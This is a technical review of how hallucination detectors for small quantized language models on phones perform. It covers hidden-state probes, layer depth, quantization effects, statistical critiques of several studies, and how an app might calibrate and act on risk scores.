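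*Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) trained the language model DeBERTa to detect hallucinations in HaluEval from the text alone. With 2,100 examples, its F1 was 0.01, meaning it found almost none of them. F1 rose to 0.70 with 5,300 examples and 0.95 with about 21,000. A probe on hidden states can work with fewer labels because the model being probed has already turned the text into useful features.

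A linear probe with a strong penalty on large weights is a good starting point for a developer with few labels, and it worked best for Lee and colleagues. The developer also needs enough examples of both correct and wrong answers. If an assistant gets 10% of its users' questions wrong, collecting 500 errors means labelling about 5,000 answers. Harder questions produce errors faster, but a probe trained on them may learn to recognise hard questions instead of wrong answers.

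### How far to trust the small differences

OpenHalDet's confidence intervals show which comparisons have enough data. For Llama 3.2 3B, the TriviaQA test set has 1,964 answers, and the interval for MIND's AUROC is 0.846 to 0.876. HumanEval, one of the two code datasets, has only 33 answers, and perplexity's interval is 0.30 to 0.77. Nearly all the HumanEval AUROCs are multiples of 1/230, which implies 10 answers in one class and 23 in the other. The overall average weights HumanEval and TriviaQA equally, so the 0.01 gap between MIND and SAPLMA isn't a reason to prefer either.

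Li and colleagues also used the test data to choose the direction of each detector's score, which inflates the AUROCs of weak detectors. None of the AUROCs for the 3-billion-parameter model is below 0.5, although some should be by chance. On HumanEval, a detector with no signal would average an AUROC of about 0.59 in the better of its two directions.

CCS's average of 0.567 is poor evidence that it detects anything. If the timing runs had ten right and ten wrong answers, a useless detector would average about 0.61, so SAPLMA's 0.583 with 60 training answers would be no better than guessing.

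### Do rankings reverse between small models?

Mittal and Mittal tested conditions closer to a phone's. They ran Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B in 4-bit NF4 and asked each model 200 TriviaQA questions without supplying any documents. The whole audit took about six hours on a T4, a modest GPU available through Google Colab. It compared four detectors, and the table gives their AUROCs with 95% confidence intervals:

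| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Token margin | 0.718 (0.573–0.838) | 0.887 (0.815–0.946) |
| Lexical overlap, five samples | 0.836 (0.746–0.908) | 0.873 (0.767–0.965) |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.691 (0.499–0.859) | 0.892 (0.798–0.964) |
| SelfCheckGPT with entailment, five samples | 0.723 (0.543–0.883) | 0.856 (0.720–0.960) |

Semantic entropy came last for Llama and first for Qwen. The Spearman correlation between the two models' rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, was −0.80. Mittal and Mittal conclude that the ranking inverts between the models and that published rankings don't transfer to small quantized models.

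The data are too weak to support that conclusion. Four detectors have only 24 possible rankings, and 8 of those have a correlation of at least 0.80, positive or negative, with any given ranking. Two random rankings would therefore correlate this strongly a third of the time.

The rankings also depend on very few correct answers. Only 12 of Llama's 200 answers and 5 of Qwen's counted as correct. Each of Qwen's five determines a fifth of the AUROC, and the best and worst detectors differ by only 0.036. The worst detector would have closed that gap by ranking one correct answer on the right side of 35 more of the 195 wrong ones. The detectors' confidence intervals all overlap within each model, as the paper acknowledges, but that doesn't prove the detectors are equally good, particularly when they score the same answers. Comparing them answer by answer would be a more sensitive test, and the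 published scores would allow it.

The low accuracy is suspicious too. In tests by Kossen and colleagues, Llama 2 7B, an older model, got 26% of TriviaQA questions right without documents, compared with 6% and 2.5% in this audit. Answers counted as correct in the audit if they matched the reference exactly or shared enough words with it. That rule may have rejected correct answers written in full sentences, which would also favour detectors that respond to length.

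OpenHalDet offers a larger test of whether rankings transfer. Across its 17 scores, which include two versions of SelfCheckGPT, the correlation between the overall rankings for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B is 0.70. OpenHalDet also includes close equivalents of the four audited detectors, with perplexity in place of token margin. On TriviaQA, these finished in the same order for all four main models: SelfCheckGPT, perplexity, lexical similarity, semantic entropy. The order changed for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, where perplexity came first. Individual detectors can still change rank a lot between models. A version of SelfCheckGPT that compares sentence similarity dropped from fourth place on Llama 3.2 3B to fourteenth on Qwen3 8B. So Mittal and Mittal's advice to retest detectors on the model that will ship is sound, even though their audit doesn't show a reversal.

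The audit also recommends lexical overlap as a low-compute baseline because its intervals overlapped those of the two more complex sampling methods. But the intervals were so wide that almost any working detector's would have overlapped them. Lexical overlap also still requires a lot of computation for a phone, since it avoids running the entailment model but compares the answer with five sampled ones. Token margin was the only single-pass detector in the audit, and for Qwen it finished 0.005 behind the best detector.

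### The failed TruthfulQA labels

The audit's second experiment used 200 TruthfulQA questions per model. It labelled each answer by comparing the answer's words with the benchmark's true and false options, a rule that can easily mislabel answers. Suppose the true option is "Biden took office in January 2021" and the false one is "He became president in 2020". The wrong answer "Biden took office in 2020" shares four words with the true option and two with the false one, so it would be labelled correct.

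The rule marked 62% of Llama's answers and 59.5% of Qwen's as correct, but Mittal and Mittal cite published accuracies below 30% for models of this size. All four detectors scored between 0.46 and 0.59, and seven of the eight confidence intervals included 0.5. Mittal and Mittal attribute these scores to the labels, because the same detectors worked on TriviaQA.

The labels are probably only part of the explanation. If half the answers marked correct were actually wrong and there were no other mistakes, the formula for labelling errors gives a measured AUROC of 0.65 for a detector whose true AUROC is 0.80. That is well above most of the audit's results. OpenHalDet labelled TruthfulQA answers from the same Llama model with a judge, and the similar detectors still did poorly:

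| Detector | Audit, word-overlap labels | OpenHalDet, judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Token margin or perplexity | 0.481 | 0.558 |
| Lexical overlap or similarity | 0.462 | 0.618 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.513 | 0.544 |
| SelfCheckGPT with entailment | 0.590 | 0.663 |

All the scores are higher with the judge's labels, although the rule for choosing the score's direction may have contributed to the increase. Perplexity and semantic entropy are still weak, as one would expect if the model repeats misconceptions confidently and consistently. SAPLMA and MIND did much better on the same OpenHalDet answers, so hidden-state probes are the obvious detectors to add to the audit. Mittal and Mittal left these probes for future work, along with separate tests of how 4-bit weights affect the answers and the detectors.

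## At what depth is the signal found, and does quantization weaken it?

A developer adding a hidden-state probe to an app has to choose which layer it reads, and needs to know whether a probe trained on the 16-bit model will still work on the 4-bit one. There is reasonable evidence about layers but much less about quantization. Mittal and Mittal list quantization among four reasons to doubt published detector rankings.

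### The best layers in two small models

Liu and Xu (April 2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Internal Hallucination Detection in Quantized LLMs*, compared the layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They used TruthfulQA and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set about everyday knowledge. They paired each question once with the right answer and once with a randomly chosen wrong answer, so this is a supplied-answer test. The models ran in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format.

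Each run used 256 items per dataset, and Liu and Xu did five runs. In each run they trained the detectors on four-fifths of the items, tested them on the rest, and rotated until every item had been in a test set. All three detectors read the last token's hidden state. The residual probe is a logistic regression on that state. The second detector uses Mahalanobis distance, and the third adds a summary of the layer's attention to the residual probe's input. The table gives the average AUROC at the best layer, with the standard deviation between runs for the residual probe:

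| Dataset | Model | Residual probe | Mahalanobis distance | Probe with attention | Best layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.869 ± 0.037 | 0.839 | 0.869 | 16–19 of 28 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.826 ± 0.030 | 0.791 | 0.826 | 8–10 of 16 |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.786 ± 0.040 | 0.680 | 0.786 | 15–18 of 28 |
| CommonsenseQA | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.695 ± 0.056 | 0.632 | 0.695 | 8 of 16 |

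Mahalanobis distance did worse on average in all four cases, although it did better in some TruthfulQA runs on Qwen. Adding attention made no difference, which isn't surprising because the method reduces it to two numbers. For each head, the method calculates the entropy of the eigenvalues of $D - A$, where $A$ is the attention map and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of each token's total attention. It then adds the mean and standard deviation of these entropies across heads to the hidden state.

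Those two numbers may also contain little useful information. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so $D - A$ is triangular and its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries. If $D$ contains the total attention each token gives, which is always 1, each eigenvalue is 1 minus the token's attention to itself. In that case, the two numbers don't reflect which earlier words the answer drew on, unless Liu and Xu made the maps symmetric first, which they don't mention. The result is therefore not evidence against other attention features, such as source-attention ratios.

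The best layers all lie between 50% and 70% of the way through the model. They stayed in that range when Liu and Xu used 512 items and in two runs with Qwen2.5 7B. Liu and Xu suggest, but didn't test, that by this depth the model has encoded the meaning of the text but has not yet turned it into a choice of next token.

### How far other studies agree

For supplied answers, Aiersilan reports that the best layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B were 13 to 18 of 32, or 41% to 56% of depth. They were deeper in Qwen2.5 7B, at 19 to 25 of 28, or 68% to 89%.

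Most of the disagreement about Qwen comes from one result. On HaluEval, a small neural network did best at block 25, with an AUROC of 0.998, while a linear probe scored 0.997 at block 19. When many layers give nearly perfect scores, which one ranks first is largely chance. On the three natural-language datasets, the linear probe's best blocks for Qwen were 19, 19 and 20, at most 71% of depth. Both studies found that the signal peaked later in Qwen than in Llama, so a developer can't assume that the same percentage depth suits every model.

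The choice of layer matters less than these ranges suggest, since Aiersilan estimates that using a single fixed layer per model would reduce detection performance only slightly. The choice may matter even less when a model writes its own answers. In *DECK*, a study of which detectors catch which errors, Chauhan (2026) trained linear probes on Llama 3 8B's answers to 500 TriviaQA questions. The AUROCs at layers 8, 16, 24 and 32 of 32 were 0.71, 0.71, 0.70 and 0.74, and the confidence intervals overlapped almost completely.

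Depth mattered more when Chauhan applied these probes to SelfAware, a set of questions with no known answer. The AUROC was 0.63 at layer 8 and 0.61 at layer 24, but 0.47 at layer 16 and 0.43 at the last layer. Only 36 of the 500 responses counted as correct, and after a correction for testing four layers, only layer 8 was distinguishable from chance. This weak evidence suggests that the best layer may differ between familiar and unfamiliar questions. A developer can save the states of several layers in one run, train a probe on each and compare the probes on both kinds of validation question.

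### How rounding changes a hidden state

*When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) describes a common rule for 8-bit weights. The weights that produce one number of a layer's output share a step size $s$, and the software rounds each weight to a whole number of steps:

$$s = \frac{\max |w|}{127}, \qquad \tilde{w} = s \cdot \text{round}(w/s).$$

If the largest weight is 0.635, the step is 0.005, and a weight of 0.1234 becomes 25 steps, or 0.125. With 4-bit integers from −7 to 7, the same weight would become one step, or about 0.091, an error 20 times as large. Real 4-bit formats have smaller errors. NF4 gives each small block of weights its own scale and puts its 16 levels closer together near zero, where most weights lie. AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to find a rounding that changes the model's output less.

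Every number in a layer's output adds up thousands of these small errors, many of which cancel. The remainder enters the residual stream, and later layers process the altered state and add errors of their own. If the total error at the probe's layer is $\varepsilon$, the probe computes

$$w \cdot (h + \varepsilon) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + w \cdot \varepsilon.$$

Here $w$ stands for the probe's weights. An error at right angles to them has no effect on the score, however large it is.

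Some software also rounds activations, which can do more damage than rounding weights. A few numbers in a hidden state are often far larger than the rest, as Khatri (2026) notes in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*. If the largest is 100 and all the numbers share one 8-bit scale, the rounding step is 0.79, and any number smaller than 0.39 becomes zero. *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) measured the effect in models that search for documents. Rounding activations to 8 bits disturbed the results about as much as rounding weights to 4 bits, and much more than rounding weights to 8 bits. The sizes of these effects may differ in models that write text, but a developer still needs to know whether an "8-bit" model rounds only its weights or its activations too.

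Quantization could affect a detector in three ways. The model might make more errors, its hidden states might separate right from wrong answers less well, or a probe trained at full precision might stop working. A study that measures one of these effects doesn't settle the other two.

### Does the quantized model make more errors?

Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, asked models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to judge whether statements were true. They also had them answer TruthfulQA questions in their own words, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The two 2-bit versions replace groups of weights with entries from lookup tables called codebooks:

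| Version | Simple statements judged correctly | Negated statements | Two statements joined by "and" | Truthful answers on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 97.2% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 60.1% |
| 4-bit AWQ | 95.1% | 91.8% | 90.4% | 59.6% |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 96.8% | 93.4% | 94.9% | 59.2% |
| 2-bit, one 16-bit codebook | 85.1% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 59.7% |
| 2-bit, two 8-bit codebooks | 68.5% | 49.4% | 81.1% | 56.2% |

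Most of the losses at 4 bits are small, but their size depends on the quantization method. AWQ raised Llama's error rate on joined statements from 5% to 10%, while GPTQ left it unchanged. On the same task, AWQ lowered Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy from 92% to 74%, while GPTQ raised it slightly. If errors double and the detector still catches the same share of them, twice as many go undetected.

At 2 bits, the version with two codebooks did no better than guessing on negated statements. The paper's text attributes this result to the other 2-bit version, but its results show the opposite. Larger models lost less accuracy. With one 16-bit codebook, accuracy on simple statements fell by 12 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by less than 1 point for the 70B model. Phone-sized models might therefore lose more than the 8B model, but Fu and colleagues didn't test any. The results also may not apply to models trained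 for 2-bit weights from the start, such as Apple's.

The TruthfulQA column is harder to interpret because "I have no comment" counts as truthful, and the versions also differed in how often they gave informative answers. GPT-4o rated 27% of the original model's answers as informative, compared with 23% to 24% at 4 bits and up to 44% at 2 bits.

### Can a new probe still separate right from wrong?

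Fu and colleagues also trained logistic regressions on the hidden states of the original Llama 3.1 8B and its 4-bit AWQ version, using statements on five topics, such as cities and chemical elements, and tested them on a sixth. In both versions, accuracy rose steeply up to the middle layers and then levelled off near 100%. They also compared the distance between true and false statements with the spread inside each group, and this measure was highest for the original model. Quantization may therefore have moved the groups closer together without making them overlap enough to lower a probe's accuracy on such easy statements.

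The probes' accuracy also barely changed when Fu and colleagues told the model to lie. They conclude that quantized models "know" the truth internally, meaning that a linear classifier can separate true from false statements. This doesn't show that a probe can catch hallucinations, because a model told to lie may still encode the right answer, while a model that hallucinates may not encode it.

Chauhan's comparison is closer to real use because it uses a model's own answers. Chauhan ran the same questions and answers through Llama 3 8B in NF4 and 16-bit form, and trained a separate probe on the last layer of each. The AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.72 for NF4 and 0.74 for 16-bit. With 250 answers in the test set, each confidence interval is about ±0.06, so NF4 may have lowered the AUROC by a few hundredths or not at all. Chauhan didn't repeat the comparison at the middle layers.

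Liu and Xu's 8-bit check is less informative than their main experiment. They quantized Qwen2.5 1.5B with Quanto and trained new probes on 128 items per dataset. From BF16 to 8-bit, the residual probe's AUROC rose from 0.668 to 0.676 on TruthfulQA and from 0.830 to 0.852 on CommonsenseQA. The best layers were still 18 and 19 of 28. With 64 items in each class, an AUROC of 0.67 has a standard error of about 0.05, so these increases don't show that quantization helps, and a small loss could have gone unnoticed.

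The baseline for this check is also unreliable. On TruthfulQA, the BF16 probe scored 0.668 with 128 items but averaged 0.869 with 256, a gap more than five times the standard deviation between runs. More training data should help a probe with 1,536 weights, but on CommonsenseQA the score fell from 0.830 to 0.786 when the number of items doubled, so sample size alone doesn't explain the difference. The 8-bit check would need repeating with the larger samples.

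Liu and Xu did one run with Qwen2.5 7B at 8 bits. The residual probe scored 0.927 on TruthfulQA and 0.912 on CommonsenseQA, while the two BF16 runs scored 0.920 and 0.930 on TruthfulQA and 0.847 and 0.902 on CommonsenseQA. They tested nothing at 4 bits. The only sign of harm they mention is that they dropped an experiment on matching signals across languages because the signal was too weak at low precision.

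Aiersilan's high scores at 4 bits can't show how much quantization weakened detection, because that study had no full-precision control. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) is better suited to this question because it tests the same models on the same datasets at 16, 8 and 4 bits. But its detector estimates the model's uncertainty, so the comparison doesn't cover probes trained on hidden states.

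### Moving a probe to the quantized model

Unlike a new probe, one trained at full precision can't adapt to hidden states altered by quantization. *Efficiently Training A Flat Neural Network Before It has been Quantizated* (2025) describes the rounding error of activations by its mean and variance. The same distinction is useful for a probe's score, because a shift that is equal for every answer has a different effect from one that varies between answers.

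Take the three-number probe from earlier, with weights $(0.5, 0, 4)$, and suppose quantization lowers the third number of every hidden state by 0.2. Every total then falls by $4 \times 0.2 = 0.8$. The Biden answer's total drops from 1.75 to 0.95 and its risk from 0.85 to 0.72. If the same shift hit the six answers from the AUROC example, their risks would change as follows:

| Answer | Risk at full precision | Risk after quantization |
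|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Wrong | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Wrong | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Right | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Right | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Right | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The order hasn't changed, so the AUROC is still 0.89. But a threshold of 0.6, which caught two of the three errors at full precision, now catches only one. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 restores the original result.

A new threshold doesn't help if the error varies between answers. Suppose quantization lowers only the second wrong answer's score, from 0.64 to 0.44. That answer now ranks below the right answer at 0.52, and the AUROC falls to 7/9, or 0.78. Retraining might recover some of the loss if other numbers in the hidden state still separate the two answers.

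Khatri trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B and moved them between 32-bit and two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, without retraining. Khatri didn't quantize the weights to 8 or 4 bits. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. When the probes read the last prompt token, changing the format or the batch size (the number of texts processed together) altered accuracy by at most 0.47 percentage points. It changed 0.076% of verdicts, about equally in both directions.

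These changes were much smaller than those from 4-bit weights. In BF16, changing only the batch size moved the hidden states by about 0.5% to 1.3% of their length. Chauhan reports an average cosine similarity of 0.98 between NF4 and 16-bit states, which for vectors of equal length corresponds to a difference of $\sqrt{2(1-0.98)} = 20\%$ of their length. Quantization errors are also less random. Each weight has the same rounding error for every input, so part of the effect can shift all the scores in one direction, as in the table. Khatri's results therefore don't show that a probe would still work with 4-bit weights, and the paper leaves quantized weights for future work.

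Differences in the generated text can matter more than the rounding itself. Changing the batch size in BF16 changed the generated tokens within the first 20 in 25% of cases. Across all the changes Khatri tested, the probe's classification at token 20 flipped in 12.9% of cases where the text had diverged and in 0.15% where it hadn't. A 4-bit model will also write some answers differently from the original, so labels for the original's answers don't apply to them.

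The safest approach is to train the probe on labelled answers from the quantized model. A developer who already has a full-precision probe can first run the same few hundred texts through both versions of the model and compare the scores, which needs no new labels. If the scores differ by a nearly constant amount before they are converted to risks, adding that amount to the probe's constant $b$ corrects the threshold. If the difference varies widely between texts, the probe needs retraining.

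Both versions also have to produce valid numbers. Gemma 3 4B's hidden states overflowed in FP16, which can't store values above 65,504, at three of the four layers Khatri read. This happened on every dataset, so no probe could have used the hidden states from those layers.

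## How would an application on the device use the score?

Before an app can use a score, it needs access to the numbers the score is calculated from. That access depends mainly on whether the developer ships a model with the app or calls the one built into the phone.

### Reading the signals from a model in the app

An application can get token probabilities from the llama.cpp server by setting `n_probs` in its request. A value of 100 returns the 100 most likely candidates at each position, which is the number Gabriel and Wang's first-token score uses. A detector needs the probabilities from before the sampling filters, so the setting that returns filtered probabilities should stay off.

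Getting hidden states takes more work. The server can return a vector for every input token, but only through a separate request, and its documentation lists no way to choose the layer. A probe on a middle layer therefore needs some programming. llama.cpp's example program *eval-callback.cpp* registers a function that runs at every step of the model's computation. A developer can use such a function to copy the hidden state at the chosen layer. A llama.cpp debugging tool can filter the intermediate results by name, which helps to find the right one. Copying data from the GPU for every token may slow generation, so the developer should time it.

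MLX, Apple's open-source framework for numerical computing, also gives good access to hidden states. According to Crosley's *Core AI*, the developer embeds the framework in the app and selects a model. The model's layers are then ordinary code, which the developer can change to return a hidden state along with the logits.

### What the built-in models expose

Apple's built-in model gives an app much less information. The settings in Apple's *GenerationOptions* control how the model picks tokens, how long its reply can be and how it uses tools, but none lets an app request token probabilities. Gubarenko's *iOS 26*, a record of an Apple question-and-answer session, reports that the interface didn't expose them in that version. Another developer asked about them in a later forum thread, *On Model Control & Metadata*. An Apple engineer replied by suggesting tools for evaluating other models and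 didn't say whether the probabilities would become available.

An app that uses this model can still run black-box checks. According to Gubarenko, the app can open several sessions to request several answers, and can restrict a reply to "yes" or "no", which suits a model judging its own answer. These checks should run while the app is open, because Apple warns developers in the thread *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning* that iOS may delay or cancel excessive background requests. Gemini Nano is a system model too, so an Android app can likewise read only what Google's interface returns.

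To use a probe on an iPhone, a developer can supply a model instead of using Apple's built-in one. Apple's *Foundation Models* describes how an app can run an open-source model through the same interface, after the model is exported with Apple's Core AI framework. The app then has to download and store that model, which takes 1.6 GB for our 4-bit assistant.

### Why compiled models hide their layers

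Phone accelerators usually run a model as a graph, a fixed list of operations that a compiler prepares in advance. The compiler merges neighbouring operations and reuses memory once no later operation needs its contents. The hidden state at layer 16 may therefore exist only briefly, in a form the app can't reach.

The app receives only the outputs that the developer declared. Apple demonstrates this with a model for the game Snake, which takes the board's features as input and returns logits. A language model that returned only logits would support perplexity and margin but not a probe. Apple's *Meet Core AI* (2026) also describes compiling models ahead of time, so the developer has to plan for the probe before compiling. PyTorch's ExecuTorch and Google's LiteRT, which are also on-device runtimes for exported models, raise the same problem.

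One solution is to declare the hidden state as an extra output. The hidden state takes only 6 kB per token, but the compiler may no longer merge the operations around it. Another is to build the linear probe into the graph, which then returns one extra number per token. This needs less copying, but changing the probe's weights means exporting the model again, unless the graph takes the weights as an input. If prefill and decoding use separate graphs, both may need the extra output.

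### Turning a score into a probability

A probe's risk of 0.85 doesn't necessarily mean that 85% of such answers are wrong. A probe trained on few labels is often overconfident, and perplexity isn't a probability of error at all. Platt scaling corrects this with a logistic regression that has only one input, the raw score $s$:

$$p = \sigma(a s + c).$$

The developer fits $a$ and $c$ on labelled answers that weren't used to train the probe. Suppose this gives $a = 0.6$ and $c = -0.5$. The Biden answer had a raw total of 1.75, which becomes $0.6 \times 1.75 - 0.5 = 0.55$, so its risk falls from 0.85 to 0.63. As long as $a$ is positive, the answers stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. Badu's method ends with a logistic adjustment of this kind.

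The calibrated risk also depends on how common errors were in the calibration data. Suppose half of those answers were wrong, but only 30% are wrong in the finished app. If right and wrong answers otherwise score as before, the developer can correct for this by adding the difference in log-odds to the total:

$$\ln\frac{0.3}{0.7} - \ln\frac{0.5}{0.5} \approx -0.85.$$

The Biden answer's total falls to −0.30 and its risk to 0.43.

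With calibrated risks, the developer can choose a threshold from the costs of the two kinds of mistake. If showing a wrong answer costs $C_{\text{miss}}$ and flagging a right one costs $C_{\text{false}}$, flagging is better when

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

In a quiz app, showing a wrong answer might be as bad as withholding a right one. The threshold is then 0.5, and the app shows the Biden answer. In an app about medicines, showing a wrong dose might be nine times as bad as withholding a right one, which gives a threshold of 0.1.

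### What happens to 1,000 answers

Suppose the assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 wrong. The detector catches 70% of the wrong answers and flags 25% of the right ones. These rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.80 if the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

The detector flags 210 wrong answers and 175 right ones, 385 in total. If the app withholds them all, the user sees 615 answers, 90 of them wrong. The error rate among the answers shown falls from 30% to 14.6%, but the user loses a quarter of the right answers.

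A lower threshold catches more errors but also flags more right answers. If the same detector were set to catch 90% of the errors, it would flag about 53% of the right answers. Only 357 of the 1,000 answers would remain, and 8.4% of those would be wrong.

The results also depend on how often the assistant is wrong to begin with. The table keeps the original threshold, which catches 70% of errors and flags 25% of right answers:

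| Wrong answers before checking | Answers flagged per 1,000 | Share of flagged answers that are wrong | Share of shown answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 295 | 24% | 4.3% |
| 30% | 385 | 55% | 14.6% |
| 60% | 520 | 81% | 37.5% |

If a detector has an AUROC of 0.80, most of its flags are false alarms when errors are rare. When the model gets most answers wrong, most flags are correct, but more than a third of the answers the detector doesn't flag are still wrong.

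### What to do with a flagged answer

The app can show a flagged answer with a warning, withhold it or try to improve on it. The next table compares these options for the 385 flagged answers. For illustration, it assumes that a second detector, which compares five extra samples, catches 80% of the wrong answers it receives and flags 40% of the right ones. It also assumes, again for illustration, that retrieving a source or asking a larger model gives the right answer to 80% of the flagged questions.

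| Response | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Extra answers generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 700 | 300 | 0 |
| Warn | 700, of which 175 have a warning | 300, of which 210 have a warning | 0 |
| Withhold | 525 | 90 | 0 |
| Sample five more, withhold if flagged again | 630 | 132 | 1,925 |
| Retrieve a source or ask a larger model | 833 | 167 | 385 |

A warning keeps every answer available, but its value depends on how users respond. If users check all 385 flagged answers and correct the wrong ones, 90 errors remain. If they check a random half, 195 remain. They have to check almost two answers for each error they find, or more than four if only 10% of the assistant's answers are wrong. Users may learn to ignore warnings that are so often false. Neither Bhatnagar and colleagues nor Mittal and Mittal tested how users respond, so a developer would have to test this with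 real users.

Sampling is much cheaper when only flagged answers need it. If a share $q$ of answers is wrong, and the first detector flags a share $t$ of the wrong answers and $f$ of the right ones, checking with $n$ samples requires on average

$$n\,[q t + (1-q) f] = 5 \times (0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.25) \approx 1.9$$

extra answers per question instead of 5. Generating the samples one after another would add an average of 2.3 seconds on our example phone, compared with 6.0 seconds if every answer needed them. The wait is uneven, because most questions have no delay and flagged ones still take the full 6.0 seconds unless the phone decodes the samples in parallel.

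The second check can't recover the 90 errors that the first detector missed. Its main benefit is clearing right answers that the first detector flagged. In this example it clears 105 of them, but it also clears 42 wrong answers. A lower first threshold would miss fewer errors but send more answers to the second check. Catching 90% of errors would raise the average to 3.2 extra answers. The two detectors may also miss the same errors. If the model repeats a wrong date in every sample, sampling can clear an answer that a probe had correctly flagged.

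Retrieval and larger models can correct a wrong answer, but they can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Of the 385 flagged answers, 175 were already right, so the second attempt has to be right more than 45% of the time to help. The flagged questions are probably harder than average, so the developer should measure the larger model's accuracy on them rather than rely on its overall accuracy, which is likely to be higher.

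Both options also have practical limits. According to *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*, Apple's on-device model has room for 4,096 tokens, which the question, the retrieved passages and the answer must share. An app can instead send the request to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers, which allow 32,000 tokens. But Gubarenko notes in *WWDC26* that these servers may reject requests from an app that sends too many in a short time. The app therefore needs a fallback for rejected requests, as it does for when the phone has no connection.

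### Routing risky questions to a stronger model

Bhatnagar and colleagues propose using the detector from *HALT*, which reads the question's hidden states, as a router. The assistant starts to answer while the detector calculates a score. If the score indicates low risk, the user sees the answer without delay. If it indicates high risk, the assistant discards the text and sends the question to a stronger model, retrieval or another check. They estimate that rerouting a question wastes less time than generating one token, not counting the stronger model's response time.

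They report no results for this router. The introduction to their January 2026 preprint has the placeholder "xxx" where the improvement in accuracy should be. What they do report is how accuracy changes when the app withholds the riskiest answers. The first two columns below give their results for Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, and the other two follow from them:

| Answers shown | Accuracy of shown answers | Errors caught | Share of withheld answers that were right |
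|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85.7% | 0% | – |
| 80% | 91.6% | 53% | 62% |
| 60% | 95.6% | 82% | 71% |
| 40% | 97.7% | 94% | 78% |

The ranking is useful, but most of the withheld answers were right. A router would therefore send the stronger model many questions that the small one had already answered correctly.

The starting accuracy of 85.7% is also doubtful. Elsewhere, the preprint gives the same model an accuracy of 56.7% on TriviaQA, across 20,000 training and 11,313 test questions combined. Both figures could be right only if the model correctly answered about 40% of the training questions and 85.7% of the test questions. If the true accuracy is 56.7% and the detector flags the same shares of right and wrong answers as in the 80% row, accuracy among the shown answers would be about 70%, not 91.6%.

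### Stopping in the middle of an answer

A score based only on the question can't reflect a slip during the answer, such as continuing "Adam" with "Levine" instead of "Smith". Reading the answer as it appears can help. When Bhatnagar and colleagues trained detectors on the question and part of the answer, the AUROC rose from 0.822 with the first 5% of the answer's tokens to 0.871 with all of them. But an app doesn't know how long an answer will be until the model finishes it, so a practical version would have to use a fixed number of tokens instead of a percentage. These AUROCs are also hard to reconcile with the main results, where the question alone gave 0.873.

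Stopping the model is technically simple. According to Gubarenko, an iPhone app can display text as it arrives and cancel the request at any point. However, a probe would need a model that exposes its hidden states.

False interruptions are the harder problem, because a long answer gives the detector many chances to raise one. Suppose a detector flags 5% of correct names and dates, and an answer contains 40 of them, all correct. If the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is

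$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 87\%.$$

To interrupt no more than 10% of such answers, the detector could flag only about 0.26% of correct names and dates, and a threshold strict enough to do that would miss many errors. In practice, false alarms often cluster, so the developer should record the highest score in each complete correct answer and set a threshold that few of these scores exceed.

Instead of stopping the model, an app can underline a doubtful date and let the model continue, or hold back each sentence until the detector has scored it. Holding back text adds a short delay, but the user doesn't see a wrong date appear and then vanish. Stopping early makes most sense when the rest of the answer depends on the doubtful claim, or when the model is about to act on it, for example by adding an event to a calendar.

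### Who loses the right answers

An overall false-alarm rate can hide large differences between groups of users. Suppose 560 of the 700 right answers are in English and 140 are in Arabic. If the detector flags 20% of the English ones and 45% of the Arabic ones, it flags 112 and 63, the same total of 175 as before, but Arabic speakers lose right answers more than twice as often as English speakers.

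Mittal and Mittal describe the choice of detector as a question of fairness, because two detectors that each withhold 20% of answers may withhold answers to different kinds of question. They didn't break down their results by type of question, so they don't show how large the differences are in practice.

If the assistant makes more errors in Arabic, a calibrated detector will tend to give Arabic answers higher risks, including the correct ones. Separate thresholds for each language could make the false-alarm rates equal, but answers with the same calibrated risk could then be treated differently depending on their language. Mittal and Mittal cite earlier work showing that calibration and equal error rates are compatible only under narrow conditions, so the developer has to decide which kind of fairness matters more. The app's tests should report false alarms and missed errors separately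 for each language and main type of question.

Bhatnagar and colleagues tested their detector only on single questions with short contexts, and they warn that earlier turns in a conversation could change the hidden states and make the detector less reliable. An assistant that remembers the conversation therefore needs calibration data from later turns as well as first questions.

### After the model changes

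A new model requires a new probe, and a change of precision may require at least a new threshold. Adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise a model for a task, can also change the hidden states. In llama.cpp, each request can select its own adapters and their strength, so two requests to the same model file can produce different hidden states. The app should store the versions of the model, adapter and runtime with the probe, and ignore the score if they don't match the versions in use.

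Black-box checks on a built-in model need retesting too. If an app leaves a generation setting empty, the model uses a default, which Apple doesn't guarantee will stay the same after a system or model update. If a new default makes the sampling more random, the samples will disagree more often and the detector will flag more correct answers. Setting the temperature explicitly avoids this problem, but the model can still change.

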